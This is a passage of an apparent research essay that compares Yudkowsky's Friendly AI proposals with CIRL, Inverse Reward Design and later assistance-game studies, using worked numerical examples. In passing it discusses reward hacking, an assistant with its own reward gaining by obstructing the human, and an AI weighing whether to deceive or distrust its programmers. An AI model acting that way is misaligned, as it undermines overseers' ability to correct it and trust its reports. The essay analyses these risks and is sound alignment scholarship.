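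There is also a second arrangement in which neither player could do better by changing only its own policy. R does X only if H approves, and H approves of Friendly actions and says nothing about the others. This is worse than the first arrangement because H has to type nine times out of ten, but now her silence makes R certain that X is *un*Friendly. The meaning of H's silence depends on the rest of her policy, so R has to know which policy she is following.

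If H is noisily rational, the likelihoods lie between 0 and 1, and one can work backwards from Yudkowsky's figures to the rewards that would produce them. With β = 1, an option worth 1 more than another is about 2.7 times as probable. When X is Friendly, yes is 8,000 times as probable as no, which requires a difference of about 9.0. When X is unFriendly, no is 90 times as probable as yes, which requires about 4.5. Typing costs the same either way, so if R does X after a yes and drops it after a no, these differences are what H stands to lose. She loses 9.0 if R drops a Friendly X and 4.5 if it carries out an unFriendly one. (Matching the silences as well requires a typing cost of about 1.0 and an H who expects R to go ahead 73 per cent of the time when she says nothing.)

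Yudkowsky's programmer wrongly approves of one unFriendly action in a hundred but wrongly objects to only one Friendly action in 10,000. These figures make more sense as a description of what people overlook than of what they value, because it is easier to miss a flaw than to see one that isn't there. If the Boltzmann formula explained them, the programmer would mind needless caution twice as much as harm, which would be strange in someone overseeing a Friendly AI. Yudkowsky chose the figures too loosely to support firm conclusions, but they illustrate a difference between the designs. In a CIRL game, H knows θ, so she cannot overlook a flaw in X. Her only errors are slips, which the Boltzmann formula makes less frequent when more is at stake. ERS can build a programmer's ignorance directly into the likelihoods, but Yudkowsky gives no method for calculating them. CIRL gives one, though its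 results are only as good as the assumed policy.

### Saying and showing

*Masked IRL* (2025) combines demonstrations with instructions because neither is reliable alone. Many reward functions can explain the same demonstration, and real instructions are often vague. The method uses a language model to work out from the instruction which features of the situation matter, and training then discourages the reward function from depending on the rest. Where the instruction is ambiguous, the language model uses the demonstration to clarify it.

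H's actions in the office-supplies game also have direct consequences, since she ends up with two staples. Typing a remark takes little effort, and the remark can be about things that are out of sight. But to use a remark as evidence, R needs some account of why H would choose it over another, while the reward function already explains her choice of demonstration.

Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), again including Hadfield-Menell, give one such account in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, using the example of mushroom picking. The speaker knows which features make a mushroom tasty or toxic. She can tell the listener to pick a particular mushroom or state a feature's value, for instance that being blue is worth −2, and she favours whatever will earn the listener the most reward. In simulations, speakers who cared only about the current patch of mushrooms often gave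 instructions or exaggerated descriptions. When the listener had to choose from more than two patches, speakers used only descriptions, and with more patches still to come they favoured truthful ones.

Yudkowsky's programmer types "X is Friendly" because she believes it. In Sumers and colleagues' model, the speaker says whatever will make the listener act well, and she tells the truth because a truthful description remains useful in patches she hasn't seen. The listener therefore has to guess how many patches she has in mind. Sumers and colleagues found that a listener who assumed she was thinking about many patches when she cared about only one did worse than a listener who took her literally. Treating the number of patches as another unknown reduced this risk. An AI with ERS would face much the same difficulty when a programmer told it not to do something, because she might be objecting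 to that one action or to everything like it.

### A written reward function as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) considers a designer who has written a complete reward function. It proposes that a robot treat this function as "an observation about the intended reward, rather than the definition". Yudkowsky had described goals under ERS as "hypotheses about Friendliness rather than a definition of Friendliness".

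In the main example of "Inverse Reward Design", an engineer named Alice builds a robot named Rob to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She expects only dirt and grass and writes a reward function that works well on them. Rob is then deployed somewhere with lava, which Alice never thought about, and her function gives lava an arbitrary value. If Rob takes the function literally, he may drive through the lava.

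The inference has two parts:

P(w\* | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) × P(w\*)

P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β × w\*·φ̃)

Here w\* is the set of weights Alice really intends for the different terrains, w̃ is the set she wrote, and M̃ is the training environment she had in mind. The first line is Bayes' rule. In the second, φ̃ is the average amount of each terrain that Rob would cross in the training environment if he followed w̃. Multiplying these amounts by the intended weights (w\*·φ̃) gives the true value of the behaviour that Alice's function produces there. This assumes that she is more likely to write a function if it works well in the environment she has in mind, and β again controls how good she is at this. To turn the second line into a probability, Rob also has to consider the other functions she could have written. Doing this exactly is usually infeasible, so the paper uses approximations.

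Suppose Rob is considering two hypotheses that agree about dirt and grass, but one gives lava a weight of −10 and the other +10. The training environment has no lava, so the amount of lava in φ̃ is zero and Alice's function is equally probable under both hypotheses. Rob can learn a lot about grass from her function but nothing about lava, even if it includes a weight for lava.

If both hypotheses are equally likely, the average weight on lava is 0, and a robot that maximized expected reward would cross the lava whenever that was the better route. *Inverse Reward Design* therefore uses risk-averse planning. Rob samples possible weights from his belief and judges each step by the least favourable weights in the sample, so he goes round the lava. The disadvantage is that he would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold.

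The researchers tested this on simulated grids where the training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass and the test map was 5 per cent lava. The robot that treated the written function as evidence avoided lava much better than the one that took it literally, even when they had no lava detector and saw only 50 raw measurements of each square. Both did worse when the function used the output of a classifier that had to label every square as dirt, grass or target. In another test, two sensors that had always agreed in training disagreed about lava, which one of them read as the target. The robot that treated the function as evidence went to the target on which both sensors agreed.

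*Inverse Reward Design* is closer to ERS than the original CIRL game is, because it takes a stated goal as evidence. An AI with ERS also begins with a stated goal, and both designs treat that goal as a fallible account of something else. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to be more confident in some parts of its description of Friendliness than in others, but did not explain how it should tell which. *Inverse Reward Design* provides a way to do this. Rob can be confident about the terrains Alice had in mind when she wrote her reward function and should be uncertain about the rest.

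However, the method uses the same kind of likelihood as CIRL, one that depends on how much reward Alice's choice would bring. The paper shows that one approximation of the method amounts to pretending that Alice gave β demonstrations of the resulting behaviour. Rob has a fixed space of possible reward functions and cannot ask Alice anything, although the paper suggests follow-up questions as future work. The method also resembles Yudkowsky's causal validity semantics in treating a specification as the imperfect product of a design process.

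### Sentences and switches as choices

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) generalizes this approach to many kinds of human behaviour. A robot needs the set of options the person was choosing from and a "grounding", a rule that translates each option into something the robot might do. It can then apply the Boltzmann formula to the rewards of the translated options and update by Bayes' rule. For a demonstration, the options are all the paths the person could have shown the robot, and no translation is needed. For a written reward function, the options are all the functions the person could have written, and each translates into the behaviour it would produce in training.

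A sentence has no reward of its own, so it needs translating. "Do not go into the water" translates into all the paths that stay out of the water, each equally likely. The robot should not conclude that it ought to stand still, even though standing still is one of these paths. If the person wanted that, she would probably have said so, and the formula accounts for this by comparing her sentence with the others she could have used.

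Silence also counts as evidence. A person watching a robot can switch it off or do nothing, and the scheme treats doing nothing as choosing whatever the robot was about to do. Her silence is therefore evidence that she prefers that action to having the robot stop. Silence similarly favoured X in Yudkowsky's example, but here the strength of the evidence follows from the rewards. Jeon and colleagues go further and also treat her choice of method as evidence, for example when she switches the robot off although she could have corrected it with a word or a push.

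They acknowledge that a robot may be wrong about options it cannot observe, and that its inferences will then be less accurate. Some of what Yudkowsky's programmers type would be hard to fit into this framework. For example, "The programmers know what Friendliness is" gives no reason to prefer one path over another, so the grounding rule has nothing to translate it into. An AI with ERS can still use the statement to adjust the likelihoods of everything else the programmers type.

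### Likelihoods from language models

Recent work often leaves the interpretation of words to a large language model. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) gives a model a written objective, has it label preferences, and builds a reward function from those labels. In most tests, the result was closer to the true reward function than what a model produced when prompted for one directly, though the method took many more model calls. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) covers training with rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria for scoring a model's answers. It treats each rubric as one sample from a distribution of possible criteria, and describes reward hacking, where a system earns a high score without doing what the designers wanted, as overfitting to a single brittle estimate. *Inverse Reward Design* gives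 a similar diagnosis.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, come closer to the 2001 example by defining a conversational version of the assistance game in which θ is a plain-language description of what the user wants. The assistant should update its belief about θ according to how likely a user with a given intention would be to send each message. A language model can calculate a sentence's probability, but the researchers warn that typos and text length often affect the result. Their assistant instead has a model propose several possible intentions and rate how consistent each one is with the conversation.

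The assistant then asks a question only if the expected benefit of the answer outweighs the drawback of asking. On a set of household planning tasks, it satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of users' preferences, compared with 44 per cent for a system trained specifically to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. A language model simulated the users. The researchers gave the assistant a different model of the user from the one that generated the answers, so it did not know exactly how the simulated users behaved, but the results do not establish that its ratings would suit real people.

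*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes a dialogue method by Ma and colleagues that has a more direct substitute for H's policy. In that description, a language model plays the user under each candidate goal, and the method uses the resulting likelihoods in a Bayesian update. The probabilistic version in Ma and colleagues' own paper instead scores each set of goals by its share of wins in the model's pairwise comparisons.

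These comparisons concern how likely the goal is given the words, whereas Yudkowsky's likelihoods concern how likely the words are given the goal. His table separates the AI's initial opinion of X from its opinion of the programmer's reliability. If she turned out to approve of one unFriendly action in ten, the AI could therefore change 0.01 to 0.1 and recalculate. A share of wins combines the two opinions, with no separate figure for how often she is wrong.

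## The human as a second player with the same reward

In a CIRL game, H chooses her policy knowing that R is watching and will act on what it learns. R's later work counts towards her reward as much as her own does, so she may get more reward overall by accepting a little less now to leave R better informed. The office-supplies game is small enough to show exactly when teaching R increases her total reward, and by how much.

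### Making one of each when θ is 0.49

In that game, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. If R's mean estimate of θ is m, R values 90 paperclips at 90m, 90 staples at 90(1 − m), and 50 of each at 50. R therefore makes 50 of each only if 90m and 90(1 − m) are both at most 50, which means m lies between 4/9 and 5/9.

Suppose R expects H to behave like an expert who ignores the robot, making two staples when θ is below 1/2 and two paperclips when it is above. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have her make one of each when θ is exactly 1/2. R then makes 90 staples if H made two staples, 90 paperclips if she made two paperclips, and 50 of each if she made one of each.

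H can plan around these responses. If she makes two staples, the total reward for both rounds is 2(1 − θ) + 90(1 − θ), or 92(1 − θ). Two paperclips give 92θ, and one of each gives 1 + 50 = 51 for any θ. She is indifferent between two staples and one of each when 51 = 92(1 − θ), which gives θ = 41/92, or about 0.446. The same calculation for two paperclips gives θ = 51/92, or about 0.554. Between these values she should make one of each, although an expert would do so only at θ = 1/2.

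With θ at 0.49, for example, H slightly prefers staples:

| H makes | Value of her items | R then makes | Value of R's items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |
| Two paperclips | 0.98 | 90 paperclips | 44.10 | 45.08 |

By making one of each, she gives up 0.02 in the first round and gains 4.10 in the second. Theorem 3 in "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" states more generally that in some games, H's best response to a robot that expects an expert is to stop behaving like one. Users therefore have a reason to break an assumption on which the robot's learning depends, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that designers should expect experienced users to do this.

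The theorem shows only that such games exist, and in this one the benefit of departing from expert behaviour is small. If all values of θ are equally likely, expert behaviour earns an average total of 69, while H's best plan earns about 69.27. Even if R could see θ directly, the average would be only about 69.28. Other departures can lower the average, which falls to 68.1 if H makes one of each whenever θ is between 1/3 and 2/3. At θ = 0.35, for example, this plan earns 51, while making two staples would have led to 59.8.

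R has no reason to change its responses once H adopts her best plan. If H makes one paperclip and one staple, R can now infer that θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, and the mean of that range is still 1/2. But the players could also settle on a worse arrangement, in which R takes two staples as a request for paperclips and two paperclips as a request for staples. H would then do best to use this backwards code, and R would do best to go on reading it that way, but the pair would earn about 1 less on average. The best pair of policies is what H and R could achieve if they agreed on everything before H saw θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave to later work the question of how two independent players would reach such an agreement.

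### The saving from a single secret

Games in which players cooperate with different information are usually extremely hard to solve. The general form is a decentralized POMDP, in which each player may receive private observations at every step. A standard approach is to imagine a coordinator who sees the observations all the players share and gives each player instructions for every private history they might have. The number of these histories grows exponentially with the length of the game. If each player privately receives one of five signals at every step, each has about 9.8 million possible histories after ten steps. The known general algorithms take doubly exponential time.

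In a CIRL game the only private information is θ, which H sees once at the start. Theorem 1 uses this to turn the game into a POMDP with a single decision-maker, the coordinator, whose hidden states are pairs of a world state and a value of θ. With 100 world states and ten values of θ there are 1,000 hidden states, however long the game lasts. For any pair of policies in the original game, the coordinator has a policy that earns the same total reward.

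The coordinator is a mathematical device, since nobody can program a person to follow the human half of the plan. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest the solution might still help train people to be better teachers.

### Demonstrations that teach

"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" also tests whether teaching helps in a larger problem, in which a robot moves on a grid with several landmarks. The reward at each square depends on how close it is to each landmark, and θ lists each landmark's value as a number between −1 and 1. After H's half of the game, R takes over from a random square.

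R learns by a standard form of IRL, which looks for a reward function whose typical paths would pass the landmarks about as closely as H's path did. H can exploit this. In the experiment, she picks the path τ that maximizes

φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

φ(τ) adds up how close the path comes to each landmark over its length, so the first part is the reward that H collects on the way. φ_θ is the average that R would expect from many paths by someone with her θ, so the second part penalizes a path whose total differs from that average. η sets how much weight she gives to teaching compared with collecting reward. This rule approximates her best response, because calculating exactly how much each path would improve R's later choices takes too long.

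One example map has two areas with high rewards. An expert goes straight to the better one and stays there, so R learns little beyond where the maximum is. The instructive path visits both areas, and the rewards R infers from it are much closer to the true ones.

The researchers drew 500 random values of θ and tried both kinds of demonstration on each, with either 3 or 10 landmarks. They measured the reward R lost by not knowing θ, the distance between the true and inferred rewards, and the difference between the paths the two reward functions would produce. Instructive demonstrations did better on all three measures (p < 0.0001 for each). On the last two, the advantage was greater with 3 landmarks, which they took to mean that 3 landmarks are easier to teach than 10.

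The experiment used a simulated H that knew exactly how R learned and had the computing power to search for a good lesson. The result therefore shows that a well-informed teacher can improve on an expert, but not how many real users could do the same.

### A robot that expects a lesson

In that experiment, R still assumed it was watching an expert, and only H took the other player into account. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac use a building-block game to show what can go wrong when the robot makes this assumption. The game starts with one block on top of another. H wants either shape A, which needs two more blocks at the side, or shape B, which needs one at the side and one on top. H places a block, and then R places the last one.

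Suppose R initially gives A a probability of 20 per cent. If H wants A, she has to put her block at the side. An expert who wanted B would do the same half the time, so the probability of A rises only to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4), or one third, and R puts its block on top, completing B. If H puts her own block on top instead, she rules out A. Whenever R's initial probability for A is below one third, H cannot get A, and assuming that she is more rational does not help.

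A teacher who wanted B would put her block on top, since that leaves no doubt and loses her no reward. A robot that expects teaching can therefore take a block at the side as a clear request for A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible pair of policies in any game where H can signal every goal without losing reward. They test this only on the two-shape example, and leave games where one action would suit several goals to future work.

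They also respond to a worry in earlier research that such a robot depends too heavily on people really intending to teach. They argue that it gives people more control over the outcome even if its model of them is wrong. The block game supports the worry as well as the reply. With a 20 per cent chance that H wants A, the robot completes the right shape this often:

| | H builds without teaching | H teaches |
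|---|---|---|
| R expects an expert | 80 per cent | 80 per cent |
| R expects a teacher | 60 per cent | 100 per cent |

A person who wants B and doesn't think about the robot will put her block at the side half the time. The robot that expects her to be teaching it will then confidently build A. She could have prevented this by choosing the other position, so she does have more control, but only if she knows how the robot will interpret her.

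### Solving larger games

*AssistanceZero* is the largest demonstration so far of an assistant trained in this kind of game. H has a house in mind and builds it by placing and breaking blocks in a version of Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells. The assistant can see what she builds but not her plan. Both gain 1 for each correct change to the grid and lose 1 for each incorrect one.

PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method, failed almost completely. Early in training, most of the assistant's changes were wrong, so it learned to build next to nothing. Even after adjustments, it built only about 7 per cent of the house. One of these adjustments rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks. The researchers warn that this could be dangerous, because an assistant with a separate reward may gain by keeping the human from building, an incentive that the shared reward removes.

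Their own algorithm trains a neural network to predict both the goal and the human's next action, then searches possible sequences of moves. With the same simulated human, this assistant built 27 per cent of the house and reduced the human's actions from 200 to 158. In a study with real people, participants rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper and 4.0 for the human expert. The assistant could also learn from corrections. When it built the walls too high and a player broke one extra block, it removed the others.

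These results come from a game with only one real decision-maker, the assistant. The researchers fixed a model of the human in advance and trained the assistant to respond to it, so the simulated human did not adapt its actions to what the assistant still needed to learn. They had good reason not to use a perfectly rational H. Simulated players trained purely to maximize reward completed about 80 per cent of a house in three minutes, whereas real people completed 25 per cent, and these players also predicted people's next actions poorly. The model they chose combined imitation of recorded players with some planning, and it closely matched people's pace. It could pick up any teaching habits present in the recordings, but it could not work out a better way to teach a new assistant.

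Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also fix a model of the user for their conversational assistant, because existing methods for solving assistance games cannot handle goals expressed in ordinary language. The assistant looks only a step or so ahead, but when deciding whether to ask a question or act at once, it accounts for the possibility that the user will correct it afterwards. When corrections were easy to make, it often calculated that asking would be no better than answering and waiting to be corrected if it was wrong. General-purpose language-model agents adapted less well, and they asked for fewer clarifications the more they reasoned.

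In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, both players learn. The human rarely changes her policy, so that the assistant has something stable to learn, and the assistant adapts quickly when she does change it. They learn faster if they agree beforehand on a code in which certain sequences of her actions tell the assistant which policy to use. However, the assistant sees the reward after each round, which is an important advantage over R in the original CIRL game, which never sees it. Each round is also a single exchange, whereas CIRL describes long interactions under one fixed preference, which the researchers list as a problem still to solve.

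### Programmers as part of the world

ERS has no second player of this kind. Yudkowsky treats a goal that a programmer writes into the AI as equivalent to sensory data: "Programmer X thinks supergoal content Y is correct." The AI doesn't work out what reward the programmer would get from typing one thing or another, or how she expects it to respond.

The programmers in *Creating Friendly AI* take an active role, though. To explain why an AI should never hide its thoughts from them, Yudkowsky lists what it must understand about being corrected. The programmers look at their monitors and form a picture of the AI, including its current beliefs about Friendliness. They compare those beliefs with their own better ones, then plan and carry out actions to bring the AI's beliefs closer to theirs. This is very close to what H does when she chooses a demonstration for its effect on R.

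But the AI uses this account to see what it would lose by deceiving the programmers, and Yudkowsky does not use it to say how the AI should interpret their words. A robot that knows H is teaching can learn more from the same action, as the block game shows, and ERS has no equivalent. ERS does address how the human learns what the robot believes, which H must know to teach well. In CIRL she can always calculate this. Yudkowsky's programmers have to examine the AI to find out, so he makes it the AI's duty to keep their picture of it accurate.

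The formal model most like ERS in this respect is the "decision-theoretic model of assistance" that Alan Fern and colleagues published in 2014, before CIRL. In it, an assistant helps a person whose goal is a hidden part of the world's state. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the model as mathematically a special case of CIRL, with θ standing for the person's goal. But they stress that it treats the person as part of the environment, which follows fixed rules and has no incentive to teach. An AI with ERS likewise has to predict its programmers and learn from them, without treating their behaviour as half of a joint plan. However, the person in Fern's model pursues the hidden goal, while Yudkowsky's programmers only have beliefs about it.

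The assistants in the Minecraft and conversation experiments also treat the human as part of the environment. CIRL's idea of the human as a second player has therefore been hard to keep in practice, though those assistants were still useful without it. Leaving it out causes problems in cases like shape A, where a person has something to communicate but can't because the robot's model of her is fixed.

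### Unity of will

Yudkowsky calls his own idea of cooperation "unity of will". It applies when a human and an AI must decide something that affects the AI, such as which safeguards it needs. He expects them to agree if they both consider the AI in the third person. Two people judging whether a stranger is trustworthy should reach roughly the same answer, because the answer depends on facts about the stranger. A young AI that would recommend precautions for another new and untested AI should recommend them for itself too.

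People find this difficult because they automatically adjust for the speaker. If John Doe tells Sally Smith that his philosophy is "Look out for John Doe", she hears advice to look out for Sally Smith. Yudkowsky thought an AI need not make this substitution. In the CIRL paper's example, the robot that wants coffee for itself mistakenly makes the same substitution.

In CIRL, the two players have different information but the same goal, and they cannot disagree about what is worth having because one θ determines the reward of both. *Creating Friendly AI* allows the AI and humans to disagree, but Yudkowsky gives two reasons why this should rarely lead to conflict. First, cooperation with humans is very useful to the AI, so it would give up that cooperation only for something worth more. Second, he expects many disagreements to disappear. If the AI thinks the sky is sea-green and the humans think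 it is turquoise, both will move towards the real colour as they learn more, and they can leave the dispute until then. They might not be able to wait if a decision is immediate and important, such as one on which a life depends.

His second reason depends on there being a fact to converge on. There plainly is one about the colour of the sky, but ERS rests on the assumption that there is also one about the goals themselves.

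### Whose goal the machine serves

The goal in a CIRL game is H's reward, described by θ, and R has no standard by which to judge it. The definition does not require H to be selfish or kind. If θ rewards harm to a neighbour, the best pair of policies will harm the neighbour.

In ERS, the goal is not the programmers' own, and they may all be wrong about it. Yudkowsky wanted "an AI that will get it right even if the programmers get it wrong". Writing this as a CIRL game would require hiding θ from both players, which the definition of CIRL rules out. H would then have only a belief about θ, perhaps a better one than R's, and would still have reason to share it. But she would also pass on her mistakes, and R might eventually know more about θ than she did.

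The 2001 design leaves open what makes one account of Friendliness correct. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) offered an answer, which he called an update to the part of his theory that describes the objective. He begins with a man named Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, when it is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is to take box A but his volition is to have box B, so giving him box A does not help him.

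The proposal extends this from facts about boxes to whole lives. The AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had become more like the people they wish they were, and had developed together. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve. He says Steve is a danger to others, but his real motive is hatred, and he believes hatred never justifies killing. Yudkowsky would not count the murder as part of Fred's volition, because a Fred who hated less would be horrified by it. Yudkowsky also wants volitions that are further from a person's present views to have more power to prevent things than to bring them about. If the result is too confused to predict, a young AI should stop working on the problem and call a programmer, or shut down.

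This gives the external referent some content, though Yudkowsky warned that he was still working it out and might abandon it within a year. It also makes people less like players, because Fred's words and choices become one kind of evidence among others, and the AI might even use a complete readout of his brain. H in a CIRL game can settle a question about θ by answering it, but even a sincere answer from Fred may differ from what he would say after learning more.

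### More than one human

CIRL has a single H. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a version in which R serves a group of people with competing objectives, but only as an interesting extension. Those people would no longer share a reward with R or with each other. Suppose two people in the office-supplies game value a paperclip at 0.4 and 0.9, and R maximizes the sum of their rewards. R should make 90 paperclips, which are worth 36 to the first person and 81 to the second. If the first person convinces R that paperclips are worth nothing to her, it will make 50 paperclips and 50 staples instead. She then gets 50 instead of 36, so teaching R honestly is no longer her best policy, as it was when R worked only for her. The total reward falls from 117 to 100.

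Disagreement among programmers is less of a problem for ERS, at least in principle. Their remarks are all evidence about the same standard, so the AI can treat them like readings from two thermometers instead of bargaining between them. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* reintroduces competing interests, because the standard depends on what billions of people want. Yudkowsky gives the programmers no larger vote than anyone else. He proposes that the AI act where people's extrapolated wishes agree, and suggests that a strong, settled preference among 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one among 60 per cent.

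He considers giving each person a separate wish instead, but rejects it as a starting point. The programmers would have to decide who counts as an individual and how one person's wishes may affect another's, and no later vote could correct their decisions. A collective process could still choose to give people separate wishes, but the reverse would be impossible.

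## When the humans are mistaken or dishonest

An AI with ERS learns about Friendliness mostly from its programmers, so it needs some idea of how reliable they are. A young AI knows almost nothing about people, so the programmers have to supply that idea too, by typing that their own statements are usually true.

Yudkowsky concedes that this is circular but thinks the circularity does no harm if the programmers' claim to be reliable is true. Suppose they make 100 statements, each with 95 per cent confidence, and 95 are correct. Their claim to be reliable is then also correct, and the AI loses nothing by believing it. He suggests that people dislike this kind of argument because they have a lifetime of experience to check claims against, and because someone who asks for trust on her own word seems to be trying to manipulate them.

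### A ceiling on trust

The circularity does limit how far the AI can trust its programmers. Untrustworthy programmers may claim to be trustworthy, just as trustworthy ones will. If both are equally likely to make the claim, its likelihood ratio is 1, and hearing it doesn't change the AI's doubts.

Yudkowsky imagines a mature AI that reads the internet and learns something about human nature. It decides there is at least a 0.2 per cent chance that its programmers are so biased that they have overstated everything, including their own reliability. After that, no statement of theirs can raise its confidence above 99.8 per cent, unless it finds some other reason to trust them. (Strictly, the ceiling is a little higher, because biased people can be right by luck. If half of their statements were true anyway, it would be 99.9 per cent.)

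Programmers cannot avoid this ceiling by writing their claims directly into the source code, because a seed AI will eventually realize who wrote the code. Exaggeration doesn't help either, because if they state 100 things with 99 per cent confidence and only 95 are true, the AI will learn to treat "99 per cent" as 95 per cent. Yudkowsky concludes that nobody can program absolute trust into a mind that has independent grounds for doubt, and that programmers should therefore state their actual confidence.

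An AI with a 0.2 per cent doubt about the humans need not act independently of them. Yudkowsky hopes that it would assign a higher probability, above 2 per cent, to being deluded itself.

### Honest errors and deliberate lies

The damage an error does depends on what else shares its cause. Suppose the programmers are wrong about one question in 20, and the methods they taught the AI for finding errors miss one error in 20. If these failures are independent, an error goes undetected on only one question in 400. Yudkowsky therefore expects a series of honest mistakes to lower the AI's confidence in its programmers, perhaps embarrassingly, without destroying its Friendliness. The AI can use the reasoning methods they taught it to check the other things they told it.

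A programmer who lies also has a motive to corrupt the checking methods. If one answer in 20 is a lie and the methods miss every lie, one answer in 20 is an undetected lie. An AI that knows even a little about people will suspect more lies in those methods, in the source code, and especially in the assurance that the programmers can be trusted.

The AI can give a low probability to the possibility that its programmers are lying and carry on. The danger comes if it catches them in a lie about something basic to its goals and finds that they told other lies to support it. Nearly everything they taught it could then become worthless at once, which Yudkowsky calls a philosophical crisis. What the AI does next depends on whether it has any information about its goals that it considers independent of the liars. For example, Yudkowsky notes that if his institute had no part in the deception, the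 AI might still trust *Creating Friendly AI* itself. His more general remedy is causal validity semantics, which also covers faults in the AI's own design.

### Vehicle 4145

A thoughtful AI will eventually ask how its programmers know about Friendliness. Yudkowsky explores this question with a traffic-control AI that has ERS but whose goal is "Travelness" instead of Friendliness. In thousands of separate statements, its programmers tell it that vehicle 4383 should go to its destination at 40 miles per hour, that vehicle 4384 should do the same, and so on. Then a falling refrigerator hits all the programmers before they have said anything about vehicle 4145.

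The AI could form an expectation about this vehicle in several ways. It could predict what the programmers would have said and assume that saying it would not have changed Travelness. It could find the shortest description of everything it knows about Travelness, "every vehicle, 40 miles per hour", and apply that to the new case. Or it could consider how the programmers produced their statements. A brain scan would show that they had one general rule in mind and were deriving their statements from it, which suggests that the rule is better evidence than any single statement.

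Even a very weak expectation can decide what the AI does. If it sees a 10 per cent chance that Travelness is stable over time and a 10 per cent chance that the programmers would have said 40, it has a 1 per cent reason to send the vehicle at 40. If it has no reason against this, it sends the vehicle. The AI may also resist a weak instruction. If a programmer says with 0.001 per cent confidence that vehicle 4145 should travel at 39, the AI will still think 40 more likely.

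Yudkowsky could find only one sort of AI that would form no expectations at all, which is an AI that believes Travelness is whatever the programmers say and comes into being as they speak. Such an AI would have no concept of a programmer saying the wrong thing.

The traffic AI generalizes from its programmers' statements but does not yet correct them. If the programmers chose 40 because they misread a safety report, the shortest description of their statements will contain the same mistake.

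### Learning the reasons behind a judgement

Shaper/anchor semantics is Yudkowsky's method for correcting such mistakes. A shaper is anything that causes a person's moral beliefs. It may be an explicit principle, such as the equality of all people, or a habit of thought the person has never put into words. The AI learns the shapers as well as the judgements they produce, so it can work out new judgements and revise old ones.

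Suppose a programmer says that A is moral, and the AI infers that she reached this judgement from a principle, B, and a factual belief, C, which is false. The AI corrects the judgement by keeping B, replacing C with the true belief D, and deriving a new judgement, E, from B and D.

One of Yudkowsky's examples fits this pattern. Someone proposes that an AI should give half weight to the requests of people whose surnames begin with P, because they are responsible for 90 per cent of all mime performances. The principle behind this (B) is that exceptional treatment needs an exceptional reason. The statistic (C) is false, and without it these people are no different from anyone else (D), so their requests should receive full weight (E). The argument also contains a hidden assumption that mimes deserve less than other people. This assumption is a value, so correcting the statistic does not remove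 it. The AI needs another shaper that counts against it, such as moral equality.

Shapers can support or undermine each other. People generally think worse of a moral belief if they learn that it spread by appealing to hatred, or that its holder reached the conclusion first and found the reasons later. Yudkowsky calls the latter rationalization, and he wanted the AI to distrust it strongly from the start. The AI would be even more distrustful of judgements that came from false factual beliefs.

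An anchor marks a judgement whose causes the programmer cannot fully explain. Suppose she forbids something, gives a bad argument for the ban, and adds that she is not sure she knows all her reasons. When the AI finds the flaw in the argument, it responds to the anchor by looking for a better reason before dropping the ban. It can ask her questions, reason from what it knows about people or, if it becomes a superintelligence, scan her brain. Programmers may be tempted to put an anchor of maximum strength on every rule they care about, but the AI would notice that the anchors all came from nervousness. If it had reason to think the nervousness misplaced, it would discount them as a group.

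Yudkowsky thought a young AI's guesses about shapers would probably be useless, or right only by coincidence, because philosophy is among the hardest subjects. He thought they might still be useless when the AI first became able to improve itself rapidly.

### What H can get wrong

In a CIRL game, H sees θ and the state of the world, so she can act badly but cannot be mistaken about the goal. She also gains nothing by lying to R, because making R's choices worse reduces her own reward. If H and R agreed on the backwards code, in which H makes two staples to request paperclips, R would understand the request and her action would not mislead it.

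Hadfield-Menell and colleagues examine only one kind of human error, imperfect choice. In their grid experiment, R did best when it expected H to be somewhere between random and optimal. However, they varied only what R expected of H, while H kept giving the same sort of instructive demonstration. The experiment therefore shows how R should interpret a competent teacher, but not how it would cope with a confused one.

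If a robot expects too much human error, the human's actions no longer affect what it does. In the office-supplies game, if R assumes that β is below about 0.34, no action by H can move its estimate of θ far enough from 1/2 to change its plan, so R always makes 50 of each.

A robot that expects the wrong kind of error can become confident of something false. Suppose H prefers staples, with θ at 0.2, but somebody has swapped the labels on her two machines, so she makes two paperclips whenever she means to make two staples. This could not happen in a CIRL game, where H sees what she has made, but a real user might not look. If R initially gives θ equal odds of being 0.2 or 0.8 and assumes β = 1, each pair of paperclips multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by about 3.3, and after five rounds they are about 400 to 1. The Boltzmann formula treats the five errors as independent, but they all come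 from one misunderstanding. Yudkowsky's distinction between independent errors and errors with a common cause therefore applies here, even though nobody has lied.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) extends the assistance game so that the robot is uncertain about the human's errors as well as her tastes. It represents the errors as independent random disturbances whose typical size both players know, so it does not cover a false belief that pushes many choices in the same direction.

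### Wanting staples, or choosing badly and wanting paperclips

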